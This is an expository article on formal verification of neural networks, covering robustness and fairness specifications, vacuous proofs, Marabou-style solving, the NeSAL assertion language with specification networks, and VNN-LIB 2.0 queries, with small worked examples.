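# Formal verification of neural networks with first-order assertion languages: what can be specified, checked and certified

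## Neural networks, logical formulas and what a verifier answers

Formal verification of neural networks aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input the requirement covers. It grew out of the verification of ordinary programs, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Turing could check his routine against the definition of the factorial, but no comparable definition exists for recognising cats correctly, so researchers who verify networks settle for narrower properties, for instance that a tiny change to a photograph does not change its label, or that an applicant's sex does not influence a loan decision. An engineer writes the property as a logical formula, and a program called a verifier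 tries to prove it or find an input that violates it.

### ReLU networks

A neural network computes a function from one list of numbers to another. An image, for example, enters as a list of pixel brightnesses. The numbers pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed constants (the weights), adds the results and one more constant (the bias) to get a sum z, and then applies an activation function to z. The most common choice in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU network repeats these steps in each layer, though the last layer often omits the ReLU. Verification starts after training has chosen the weights and treats them as constants.

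Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so y equals x₁ when x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise. The network therefore computes the maximum of its inputs.

A classifier computes one raw output, called a logit, for each class. The predicted class is the argmax, the position of the largest logit. If the logits y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 2, 1 and 0, the argmax is the first class. Many classifiers add a softmax step, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 (here about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09). Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a verifier can skip it and avoid its exponentials when only the predicted class matters. To show that the classifier predicts the first class, it is enough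 to check that y₁ > y₂ and y₁ > y₃.

### Why tests fall short

Bollig gives a second network with the same layout and different weights. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, all within 0.21 of the maximum. On (0, −10) the weights give 10.061, although the maximum is 0. A tester who tried only the first three inputs could easily take the network for a slightly inaccurate maximum function.

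One failing test refutes a claim about all inputs, but no finite number of passing tests can prove it when there are infinitely many inputs. Testing every input is impractical even if we count only the images a computer can store. A 28-by-28 grey image in 256 shades has 784 pixels, so there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such images. There can be about 10³⁷⁴ images that differ from a given one by at most one shade per pixel. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) conclude in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that cross-validation and the other statistical checks of machine learning measure behaviour only on a finite sample, so a claim about all inputs requires reasoning about the network itself.

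### Claims as formulas

Such a claim has a pre-condition, which describes the inputs it covers, and a post-condition, which describes what must then hold of inputs and outputs. The claim is that, for all inputs, the pre-condition implies the post-condition. Both are usually quantifier-free formulas, meaning comparisons joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies", with no "for all" or "there exists". If the comparisons involve only sums of variables multiplied by constants, the formula belongs to linear real arithmetic. A ReLU can also be expressed in linear real arithmetic, since y = ReLU(z) means the same as "z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z".

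The property that researchers have studied most is adversarial robustness. Take one particular input x\*, a distance d and a small number ε. Writing f(x) for the class that the network assigns to x, Xie and colleagues state robustness as

d(x\*, x) ≤ ε → f(x\*) = f(x), for all inputs x.

A common distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The pre-condition then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. In Albarghouthi's running example, brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. A counterexample, here also called an adversarial example, is an image within those limits that the network assigns to a different class.

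This is a local property because it concerns only the neighbourhood of the fixed input x\*. A proof for one photograph of a dog does not cover the next, which needs its own x\* and its own proof.

Individual fairness is the standard example of a global property, one that ranges over all inputs. Let feature i be the sensitive one, such as sex or race. The formula compares two inputs, x and x′:

xᵢ ≠ xᵢ′ and xⱼ = xⱼ′ for every other feature j → f(x) = f(x′), for all pairs x, x′.

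A counterexample is now a pair of applicants who differ only in the sensitive feature and get different results. The formula is a worst-case requirement, so a single such pair refutes it. Group fairness instead requires some parity between groups on average, as *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains.

Xie and colleagues and Bollig define "the same result" differently. Xie and colleagues require the network's output to stay the same. If f(x) is the full list of output numbers, this means the network must ignore feature i altogether. Bollig's version compares only the argmax, and only for inputs within a chosen region, so the scores may change as long as the highest-scoring class stays the same. An auditor who reads "fairness: proved" should want to know which definition the engineer used.

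"Local" and "global" describe which inputs a claim covers, not which property it asserts. *FairQuant* (2024) defines individual fairness both for one given person and for the whole input domain. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as a relation between several runs of the network. Letting x\* range over all images in the local definition of robustness does not give a usable global one. If one moves from an image the classifier labels "cat" to one it labels "dog" in steps no larger than ε, the label must change within some step. The resulting claim is therefore false of every classifier that uses two labels on such a connected space of images, however small ε is. A sensible version has to ask for less, such as a limit on how much the scores may change.

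### Proved, refuted or undecided

To check a claim, a verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy the pre-condition but violate the post-condition. The claim is proved if the verifier shows that no such values exist, and refuted if it finds some. Often the verifier runs out of time or memory, or its method cannot decide the claim, leaving it unresolved.

The field's annual competition scores each of these verdicts. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a time-out or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that reports a violation to justify its answer, because they can check its counterexample by running the network on it, whereas a proof cannot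 be checked as quickly.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it settles every claim given enough time. Neither property is enough alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "proved" is complete. Two entrants in the 2026 competition each lack one of these properties, though to a lesser degree. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the claim with approximate bounds. It is incomplete because it reports "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled and optimised points and may report a proof when that range contains no violation. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, because the true range can be wider than the estimate.

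Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Most verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified in real arithmetic may not be robust when rounding is taken into account. A few tools account for rounding. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is designed to keep its results valid for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

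A verifier can soundly prove a specification that places no constraint on the network. In logic, "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. A specification is therefore vacuously true if no input satisfies its pre-condition. Albarghouthi describes a requirement on an aircraft collision-avoidance network: if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for taking no action must stay below 1,500. Suppose an engineer also limits the aircraft's own speed to 1,000. No input meets both limits on the aircraft's own speed, so the solver finds no counterexample and the verdict is "proved", as it would be even with a threshold of minus one million. In principle, this is easy to detect by asking the solver separately whether any input satisfies the pre-condition. Robustness specifications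 never have this problem, because x\* is at distance 0 from itself and so always satisfies the pre-condition.

### Exact solving and abstract interpretation

The first of the two main techniques translates the network and the negated claim into a single formula. A solver then finds values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist. For the maximum network above, suppose the claim is that if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1. The solver looks for inputs in that range with y > 1. Since x₂ is not negative, the last two terms of y reduce to x₂, and only ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has to be split into cases. If x₁ > x₂, then y = x₁, and otherwise y = x₂. Both values are at most 1, so no counterexample exists and the claim is proved. In larger networks, every ReLU can double the number of cases. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore delays splitting.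 It solves the linear constraints first, repairs any ReLU that the solution violates, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated repairs have failed.

Abstract interpretation avoids splitting into cases by pushing a whole set of inputs through the layers together. The simplest sets are intervals. On the same claim, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1]. The second neuron also gives [0, 1] and the third gives 0, so y lies in [0, 2]. This interval is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. It proves that y never exceeds 2 but leaves the true claim, y ≤ 1, undecided. It also supplies no counterexample, because no input in the range yields 2. The bound is loose because the analysis treats the two occurrences of x₂ as unrelated. Zonotopes, a richer kind of set, preserve such relations by representing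 each value as a sum of shared unknowns. With the ReLU approximation that Albarghouthi gives, they lower the upper limit to 1.5, which still does not prove y ≤ 1.

The exact method is clearly better for a network this small. On larger networks, bounds take much less computation. Many current verifiers combine the two ideas in a strategy called branch and bound. They compute bounds, and where these are too loose, they split the problem and try again. In the example, one split is enough. Once the verifier treats x₁ > x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ separately, zonotopes give an upper limit of exactly 1 in each half.

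### What nobody can write down

Robustness and fairness both compare the network's output on one input with its output on another, and neither formula refers to what the input shows. A requirement that does is that a network steering a car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in the front view. The post-condition is simply that the output must be "decelerate". The pre-condition would have to pick out, in terms of pixel values, every image that contains a stop sign, whatever its position, shape, angle and colour. Xie and colleagues call this extremely hard, if not impossible, and add that anyone who managed it would not need machine learning, since the formula would itself be a stop-sign detector. Bollig makes the same remark about pictures of dogs.

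Robustness is a poor substitute for a formula that means "contains a stop sign". An engineer can prove robustness around each of a thousand photographs of stop signs, and the proofs will still not cover a sign at the far edge of the frame, because moving an object across an image changes many pixels by a lot. Global claims are difficult because most combinations of pixels are noise, and Xie and colleagues observe that the counterexamples often look nothing like the data the network was built for. Restricting a global claim to realistic images would require a formula for "realistic", which is no easier to write than one for "contains a stop sign".

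Someone who can model how the image is produced can partly solve this problem. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) specifies correctness through a space of possible states of the world and a process that turns each state into an observation. Its algorithm, Tiler, bounds, for every input of interest, the error of a network that predicts a camera's offset and viewing angle. This works when the scene is simple enough to describe in full, which a street with real stop signs is not. Xie and colleagues instead propose NeSAL, an assertion language in which a second trained network stands in for the concept that nobody can define.

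## Definition and theorem: the assertion language NeSAL and its translation for a solver

A NeSAL claim has three parts: a pre-condition, a list of network evaluations and a post-condition. Xie and colleagues write it on the pattern

{ pre(x₁, …, xₙ) } y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ … ∧ yₙ ← hₙ(xₙ) { post(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) }.

Each h stands for a neural network. One of them is f, the network under verification, and the others are specification networks, usually written g. The same network may occur more than once. The variable x₁ stands for the whole list of numbers that enters h₁, such as all the pixels of an image, and y₁ ← h₁(x₁) means that y₁ is the list h₁ computes from x₁. The symbol ∧ means "and". The pre-condition and post-condition are quantifier-free formulas over the real numbers. The pre-condition may contain only input variables, while the post-condition may also contain output variables.

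The claim holds if, for all inputs that satisfy the pre-condition, the networks' outputs make the post-condition true. The notation omits this "for all", which applies to every variable. A counterexample assigns a value to each of x₁, …, xₙ, so it can consist of several inputs.

The braces come from Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about ordinary programs that C. A. R. Hoare published in 1969. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} asserts that if P is true before the program C runs, then Q is true when it finishes. In Albarghouthi's toy example, the triple { x ≤ 0.1 } r ← x + 1 { r ≤ 1 } is false because x = 0.1 gives r = 1.1. Hoare logic also has deduction rules for proving triples. Albarghouthi adopted the notation for neural networks without these rules. NeSAL does the same and uses a solver to prove triples instead.

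Albarghouthi's notation already allowed several networks in the middle part, and the textbook uses this to state that a smaller network g always predicts the same label as f. NeSAL's syntax is therefore close to what existed in 2021. Xie and colleagues added the idea of using g to define a term in the claim, such as "stop sign".

### The stop-sign claim

Let f be a network that receives a picture from a car's front camera and chooses between "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate". Let g be a second network, trained to answer "yes" if a picture contains a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The requirement that the car must slow down at stop signs becomes

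{ x₁ = x₂ } y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂) { y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate }.

The pre-condition ensures that both networks receive the same picture. Without it, the claim would cover all pairs of pictures, and f would have to brake on an empty road because g detects a stop sign in some other picture. An engineer can instead drop the pre-condition and use the same variable x for both networks, but separate variables are useful when the networks expect different formats. For example, if g works at half the resolution of f, the pre-condition can set each pixel of x₂ to the average of four pixels of x₁, which is still a linear equation.

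The words "yes" and "decelerate" are shorthand, since networks output numbers. If g has one logit for "yes" and one for "no", then y₂ = yes means the "yes" logit is larger. y₁ = decelerate means the "decelerate" logit is larger than the other three.

The condition that g detects a stop sign is in the post-condition because the pre-condition may not mention outputs. This makes vacuous claims easier to miss. Many pictures satisfy x₁ = x₂, but the claim is vacuously true if g outputs "no" for all of them. The solver therefore has to check whether any input both satisfies the pre-condition and makes g output "yes", since checking the pre-condition alone would not reveal the problem. In the conference version of their paper, Xie and colleagues suspect that their own proofs about traffic signs were vacuous in this way.

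### What a specification network can be

A detector such as the stop-sign network is the simplest kind of specification network. It picks out the inputs to which a requirement applies.

An autoencoder can restrict a claim to realistic inputs. This is a network trained to reproduce its own input, so its output has the same size as its input. It usually does this well on data like its training data and badly on anything else, and a large difference between input and output is therefore a common warning sign that an input is unusual. For an original requirement P and a tolerance ε, Xie and colleagues write

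{ true } y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) { d(x, y₂) ≤ ε → P(x, y₁) }.

The pre-condition "true" places no limit on x. The post-condition requires P only where the autoencoder reproduces x to within ε. Any counterexample therefore violates P and comes from the data distribution "as captured by the autoencoder", in the words of the preprint by Xie and colleagues. The conference version omits this essential qualification when it introduces the claim. If the autoencoder copied every input perfectly, it would accept random noise as realistic and the claim would again cover all inputs, whereas one that always returned the same average picture would accept only inputs close to that picture.

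Another classifier g can also serve as a specification network, by supplying the expected output for f. The claim { true } y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) { d(y₁, y₂) ≤ ε } requires the outputs of f and g to be within distance ε of each other on every input. Its precondition is always satisfied, so the claim cannot be vacuously true.

In the claim about digits, the specification network g receives the image and outputs 1 if it detects a 2. The post-condition compares this output with f's, and the solver checks the comparison. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that first appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2025, mistakenly describe the specification network as a binary classifier that assesses whether f complies with a property. In their example, it outputs "true" whenever f correctly identifies the digit 2. But g never receives f's answer, so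 it cannot check whether that answer is right. It also does not have to be binary. An autoencoder for images of 14 by 14 pixels has 196 outputs, and a rival classifier has as many as f.

A proof of the stop-sign claim shows that f brakes on every picture for which g outputs "yes". We have to assume that these are the pictures with stop signs in them. If g fails to recognize snow-covered signs, the claim does not cover them, and f may fail to brake for them even though the proof is correct. If g classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the claim requires f to brake for the balloon, and the solver may report a counterexample in which f was right not to brake.

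Xie and colleagues suggest that engineers train specification networks themselves, or get them from public repositories or regulators. They consider it crucial to train g on different data from f, and preferable to use a different architecture and training settings. Otherwise, both networks may learn the same mistakes. If neither could recognise a snow-covered sign, for example, the solver could not expose f's failure, because g would exclude pictures of such signs from the claim.

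### From the claim to a formula

The translation is easiest to follow on a small example. Suppose a single sensor reading x, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the view an obstacle fills. The network f computes a score for braking, y₁ = x, and a score for driving on, y₂ = ReLU(1.5 − 2x). The specification network g computes v = ReLU(2x − 1), and an output above 0.5 counts as "obstacle detected". The claim is that f prefers braking whenever g detects an obstacle:

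{ 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 } (y₁, y₂) ← f(x) ∧ v ← g(x) { v > 0.5 → y₁ > y₂ }.

The solver has no command for running a network, so the translation replaces each arrow with a formula that describes the network's computation. It introduces one variable for each neuron. A ReLU neuron needs a second variable to hold the weighted sum before the ReLU. For f, with z as this extra variable, the formula is

y₁ = x ∧ z = 1.5 − 2x ∧ (z ≤ 0 → y₂ = 0) ∧ (z > 0 → y₂ = z).

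The last two conditions are the ReLU, written as two cases. For g, with w as the extra variable, the formula is

w = 2x − 1 ∧ (w ≤ 0 → v = 0) ∧ (w > 0 → v = w).

We call these formulas F and G. For each value of x, the only values of the other variables that satisfy them are those the networks compute. At x = 0.4, for example, F forces y₁ = 0.4, z = 0.7 and y₂ = 0.7, and G forces w = −0.2 and v = 0. Xie and colleagues prove this for networks of any size by induction over the layers. The inputs determine the values in the first layer, these determine the values in the next, and so on up to the outputs.

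The next step joins the two formulas with "and". The solver receives F ∧ G as a single list of constraints, and nothing in it marks f as the network under verification. If a claim evaluates a network on two different inputs, as in individual fairness, each evaluation needs its own set of variables.

The claim as a whole is now the formula (pre ∧ F ∧ G) → post, which Xie and colleagues call the verification condition. It has to be true for all values of the variables. Solvers look for values that make a formula true, so the last step negates it. An implication is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, and the negation is therefore

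pre ∧ F ∧ G ∧ ¬post.

In the example, the post-condition is an implication, so ¬post becomes v > 0.5 ∧ y₁ ≤ y₂. The solver searches for an x between 0 and 1 at which g detects an obstacle and f's output for braking, y₁, is no greater than y₂.

The negation leaves F and G unchanged. This suits solvers made for neural networks, such as Marabou and its predecessor Reluplex, which treat ReLU constraints as conditions that must hold. They can handle the negated formula without a new kind of constraint, as long as the specification network uses the kinds of layers they were built for.

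### The correctness theorem

The theorem states that f satisfies the claim exactly when the negated condition pre ∧ F ∧ G ∧ ¬post is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true. If some values make it true, those of the input variables are a counterexample.

To prove this, first suppose the solver finds values that satisfy the negated condition. These values satisfy F and G, so they are the values that the two networks compute on those inputs. The pre-condition holds for them and the post-condition does not, so the inputs violate the claim. Conversely, suppose some inputs violate the claim. Running both networks on them and recording the value of every neuron gives an assignment that satisfies the negated condition.

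The preprint by Xie and colleagues misprints this theorem, with "satisfiable" in place of "unsatisfiable", and the sentence before the theorem contains a similar slip. A tool built to the printed wording would report "proved" whenever it found a counterexample. The intended meaning is clear, because the rest of the theorem describes how values satisfying the negated condition yield inputs that violate the claim, and the preprint's background section gives the relation correctly. The conference version omits the translation and refers readers to the preprint, so anyone who looks up the theorem will find the wrong wording.

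The theorem holds for any activation function, but whether the solver can handle the translated formula depends on the function. With ReLU, the network formulas stay within linear real arithmetic. A sigmoid neuron introduces an exponential, which requires other solving methods. The theorem also assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its values.

### The search, with three different specification networks

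Like Reluplex, Marabou combines a solver for the linear constraints with case splits on individual ReLUs. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) describes the resulting search as a tree, and the formula is unsatisfiable only if every branch ends in a contradiction.

In the obstacle example, the solver might start by splitting the ReLU in g. If w ≤ 0, then v = 0, which contradicts v > 0.5. If w > 0, then v = 2x − 1, and v > 0.5 requires x > 0.75. The solver might now try x = 0.8 with y₂ = 0.8, which satisfies y₁ ≤ y₂. But x = 0.8 gives z = −0.1, so y₂ should be 0. The solver then splits the ReLU in f as well. If z ≤ 0, then y₂ = 0, and y₁ ≤ y₂ requires x ≤ 0. If z > 0, then x < 0.75. Both contradict x > 0.75. All three branches have failed, so the claim is proved.

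If g is replaced with ReLU(4x − 1) and f is unchanged, the output of g exceeds 0.5 when x > 0.375. In the case z > 0, the condition y₁ ≤ y₂ becomes x ≤ 1.5 − 2x, or x ≤ 0.5. Every x with 0.375 < x ≤ 0.5 is therefore a counterexample. At x = 0.4, for instance, g outputs 0.6, while f scores braking at 0.4 and driving on at 0.7.

With g = ReLU(x − 0.8), an output above 0.5 would require x > 1.3, which the pre-condition rules out. The solver finds a contradiction without using the formula for f. The claim is vacuously true, and it would remain so even if f always returned the decision to drive on.

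| g(x) | g(x) exceeds 0.5 when | Negated condition | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x − 1) | x > 0.75 | unsatisfiable | holds |
| ReLU(4x − 1) | x > 0.375 | satisfiable, e.g. x = 0.4 | fails |
| ReLU(x − 0.8) | never | unsatisfiable | vacuously true |

All three rows use the same network f, which selects braking exactly when x > 0.5. Which verdict to trust depends on when the car should brake. If it should brake whenever x > 0.45, f is unsafe between 0.45 and 0.5, but the proof with g = ReLU(2x − 1) does not reveal this because g detects nothing below 0.75. If it needs to brake only when x > 0.6, f is safe, and the counterexample x = 0.4 is a false alarm caused by g = ReLU(4x − 1).

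The solver reports "unsatisfiable" for both ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(x − 0.8). An engineer can tell the two apart with a second query that leaves out f and searches only for an x between 0 and 1 with v > 0.5. The solver finds one for ReLU(2x − 1), such as x = 0.8, but none for ReLU(x − 0.8), because its output never rises above 0.2. This check catches only complete vacuity. If g were ReLU(2x − 1.49), the solver would still find an x, although the claim would cover only readings above 0.995.

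### Labels and distances as linear inequalities

Claims about real classifiers involve predicted labels and distances between images, and both have to become linear inequalities before a solver for linear arithmetic can use them.

In a classifier for the ten digits, "the argmax is class 3" means nine linear inequalities joined by "and", one for each of the other logits. Negating this produces nine alternatives joined by "or", because the label is wrong if any other logit is at least as large. The solver has to rule out all nine. For the 43 classes of German traffic signs that Xie and colleagues used in their experiments, there are 42 alternatives. When the argmax is in the "if" part of a post-condition, negating the post-condition does not change it, and its inequalities are added to the list of constraints.

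Some solvers also accept maxima directly. Marabou 2.0 (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) turns m = max(a, b) into the conditions m ≥ a and m ≥ b, then splits into the cases m ≤ a and m ≤ b.

Albarghouthi assumes that ties do not occur. With the strict inequalities above, a tie counts as a violation, so x = 0.5 is one of the counterexamples for g = ReLU(4x − 1), although f gives both actions the same score there. In the standard form that Isac gives for Marabou's queries, all bounds are non-strict, so a condition such as v > 0.5 has to become v ≥ 0.5. This change can only add candidates to the search, so if the solver finds no counterexample to the relaxed query, there is none to the original.

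As a distance, Xie and colleagues use the largest difference in any coordinate, also called the L∞ distance. For two lists of numbers u and v, a limit of ε on this distance gives two linear inequalities per coordinate:

uᵢ − vᵢ ≤ ε and vᵢ − uᵢ ≤ ε, for every i.

An image of 784 pixels needs 1,568 inequalities, two per pixel. In the autoencoder claim, all of them must hold at once, because the distance bound is in the "if" part. In the claim about a rival classifier, the bound is the conclusion, and its negation requires at least one output to differ by more than ε. With ten outputs, this gives the solver 20 alternatives to check, two for each output.

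The Euclidean distance does not fit this scheme. It is at most ε when

(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … ≤ ε²,

and the squares multiply variables by each other, which linear arithmetic does not allow. No clever rewriting avoids the problem. Linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" always describe regions with flat sides, while the points within a Euclidean distance ε of a given image form a ball. NeSAL itself permits the formula, since its definition asks only for quantifier-free formulas over the real numbers. The restriction comes from the solver.

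Robustness claims can partly avoid this problem. The ball of radius ε lies inside the box of all images that differ from the central image by at most ε in each pixel, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. But a counterexample from the box may be useless because it may lie outside the ball. For 784 pixels, the corners of the box are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

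### Building the prototype from Marabou

Xie and colleagues implemented the translation in a prototype called NSV (Neuro-Symbolic Verifier). They built it on Marabou, an open-source solver that began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex. Marabou could search for values that satisfy linear and ReLU constraints, but at the time it did not accept queries about more than one network.

The researchers extended the input language to accept several networks and claims written in NeSAL, and added a record of which network each variable and constraint belongs to. They also extended the output so that NSV can use this record to report a counterexample as a set of inputs, each assigned to its network. The core of Marabou stayed essentially the same, as expected from the translation, because F ∧ G has the same form as the formula for a single larger network. However, the search has to handle the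 ReLUs of both networks.

An engineer could check such a claim today without NSV. Wu and colleagues report that a query in Marabou 2.0 can contain one or more networks, which users can load through a Python interface, adding constraints between their variables. They describe an application with a different kind of second network, an image generator trained to imitate a shift such as a change in the weather. The specification requires a classifier's prediction to stay the same on the generator's images. Marabou 2.0 also handles more than ten types of non-linear constraint, including the sigmoid, whereas the original version supported only ReLU and maximum.

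NeSAL can express the generator claim too, though in a slightly roundabout way. The pre-condition cannot feed the generator's output into the classifier, because it may not mention outputs. The post-condition can do it with an "if". Let g be the generator and c the correct label:

{ true } y₁ ← g(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← f(x₂) { x₂ = y₁ → argmax(y₂) = c }.

The variable x₂ ranges over all images, but the claim constrains f only when x₂ is the image that g produces from x₁.

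### What the language cannot express

All variables in a NeSAL claim are under an implicit "for all", so NeSAL cannot express claims in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate. For example, a bank might want to show that for every applicant its network rejects, there is an affordable change to the application that would lead to acceptance. This claim has the form "for all x there exists x′". To refute it, a solver would have to find a rejected applicant and then prove that every affordable change fails for that person, which takes more than one search for satisfying values. The solver can directly answer plain existence queries, such as the one about whether g ever detects anything.

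NeSAL also cannot express probabilities, such as the claim that f brakes for 99.9 per cent of stop signs, because it has no way to state how often each picture occurs. An autoencoder does not supply these frequencies. Its reconstruction error only separates realistic inputs from unrealistic ones, and every realistic input then carries the same weight. As Delvecchio and colleagues note, NeSAL does not measure violations. With g = ReLU(4x − 1), the obstacle claim fails on an eighth of all possible readings, but the verdict would be the same if it failed at a single point.

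NeSAL can express counts only in special cases. An engineer who distrusts any single detector can train three, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and require f to brake when at least two detect a stop sign, since this means "g₁ and g₂, or g₁ and g₃, or g₂ and g₃". An assertion can also state that at most ten inputs violate a requirement, by evaluating f on any eleven different inputs and demanding that at least one satisfy the requirement. But NeSAL has no expression for the number of inputs that have a given property, so it cannot state that f makes fewer errors at night than by day. Counting violations would rarely help when inputs are real numbers, since infinitely many real numbers lie even between 0.375 and 0.5.

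The middle part of a claim is a finite list, so NeSAL can describe behaviour over time only for a fixed number of steps. Wu and colleagues recount how researchers used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation system. The researchers encoded k copies of the robot's control network, linked each state and action to the next state, and checked whether the robot could return to its starting state within k steps. Some of the loops Marabou found also occurred on the real robot. However, a failed search for a given k does not rule out longer loops. The same limit applies to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences. Albarghouthi treats them as ordinary networks by repeating the recurrent part once per word, so a proof for ten-word sentences does not extend to eleven-word ones.

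An argument outside the language can sometimes close this gap. Suppose the solver proves a NeSAL assertion that whenever the robot is in a safe state, the action f chooses leads to another safe state. The engineer can then conclude by induction that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe forever. This works for requirements that something must never happen. A requirement that the robot must eventually reach its goal needs a different argument, such as a proof that every step brings it closer by at least a fixed amount.

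A NeSAL claim also cannot refer to the inside of a network, because its conditions may mention only inputs and outputs. However, the translation gives every hidden neuron its own variable, and users of the solver, Marabou, can constrain these variables directly. Wu and colleagues mention work that used such constraints to prove that a certain pattern of active neurons in a classifier always leads to the same prediction.

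## Definitions compared: how other specification languages differ

Xie and colleagues built their own prototype to read NeSAL. Many other solvers read VNN-LIB, a common query format, so an engineer can write a query once and pass it to any of them. The network is stored in a separate file, usually in ONNX, the standard format for trained networks.

VNN-LIB 1.0 could hardly express the stop-sign claim because it allowed only one network with one input and one output, so an engineer first had to merge f and g into a single ONNX file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the merged file is not what runs in the car, and that when a claim evaluates one network twice, merging prevents the solver from sharing bounds between the copies. Version 1.0 also had no written grammar, and solver developers implemented incompatible variants. It had no number types, so users could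 not specify whether the solver should calculate with exact real numbers or 32-bit floating-point numbers. It also had no formal semantics, which would define what a query means mathematically. Without that definition, nobody can prove that a solver answers a query correctly.

### The stop-sign claim as a query

Version 2.0, published in May 2026, accepts several networks. Suppose f and g both receive a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, f outputs logits for "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate", and g outputs logits for "yes" and "no". After a line that gives the version, the query reads:

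```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X1 float32 [1,3,32,32])
  (declare-output Y1 float32 [1,4]))

(declare-network g
  (declare-input  X2 float32 [1,3,32,32])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [1,2]))

(assert (== X1[0,0,0,0] X2[0,0,0,0]))
(assert (== X1[0,0,0,1] X2[0,0,0,1]))
; 3,070 more lines, one for each remaining value

(assert (> Y2[0,0] Y2[0,1]))
(assert (or (<= Y1[0,3] Y1[0,0])
            (<= Y1[0,3] Y1[0,1])
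            (<= Y1[0,3] Y1[0,2])))
```

Indices start at 0, so Y1[0,3] is the logit for "decelerate". The last two assertions require that g outputs "yes" and that f's output does not clearly favor braking.

A VNN-LIB query is satisfiable if some inputs make all its assertions true together. The query therefore describes the violation to be found, whereas a NeSAL claim describes the behaviour to be proved. If the query for the stop-sign claim is unsatisfiable, the claim holds, just as it does when the negated NeSAL claim is unsatisfiable.

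NSV negates a NeSAL claim automatically, but in VNN-LIB the engineer or another tool has to do it. The grammar has "and" and "or" but neither "not" nor "implies", so the engineer has to carry the negation through to the individual comparisons, as in the final assertion above. For real numbers, this doesn't limit what can be expressed, because every comparison has its opposite in the language, but it does make mistakes easier. An engineer who forgets to negate the claim and asserts that g outputs "yes" and f brakes will probably get the result "satisfiable" and an image on which f brakes correctly.

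The pre-condition x₁ = x₂ becomes 3,072 assertions because the grammar has no way to declare a common input for two networks and can compare only single elements, not whole pictures. A program would normally generate these assertions. If one is missing, the solver may report a false alarm based on two pictures that differ in that value. A proof would still be valid, since it would cover more pairs of pictures than necessary.

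A wrong assertion that narrows the search is more dangerous. If the engineer mistypes the comparison for g as (> Y2[0,0] Y2[0,0]), the query is unsatisfiable whatever the two networks compute, because no number is larger than itself. The line is still valid under the rules of version 2.0, because both sides have the same type and the indices exist. Running the query again without the final assertion, as in the earlier check for vacuity, exposes the error.

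### How exactly version 2.0 fixes the meaning

The type rules also reject indices outside the declared shape and comparisons between different number types. If g used 16-bit numbers and f used 32-bit, all 3,072 equalities would be ill-typed, because the standard does not yet convert between types. An engineer can instead declare every variable as "real", which lets the solver treat the networks as functions over exact real numbers.

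A declaration can also state how two networks are related. "Equal-to" means that two evaluations use the same model file, as in individual fairness. "Isomorphic-to" means that the networks have the same structure but may have different weights, for instance before and after retraining. A solver can then reuse bounds from one network when analysing the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to save a great deal of time but report no measurements. Neither declaration suits the stop-sign claim if the engineer follows Xie and colleagues' advice to give g a different architecture from f.

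Version 2.0 also lets queries refer to hidden layers. "Declare-hidden" attaches a variable to the output of a named node in the ONNX file, and assertions can then constrain it like any other variable. NeSAL has no such construct. A query about a hidden node has to be updated when node names in the file change, unlike a query about only inputs and outputs.

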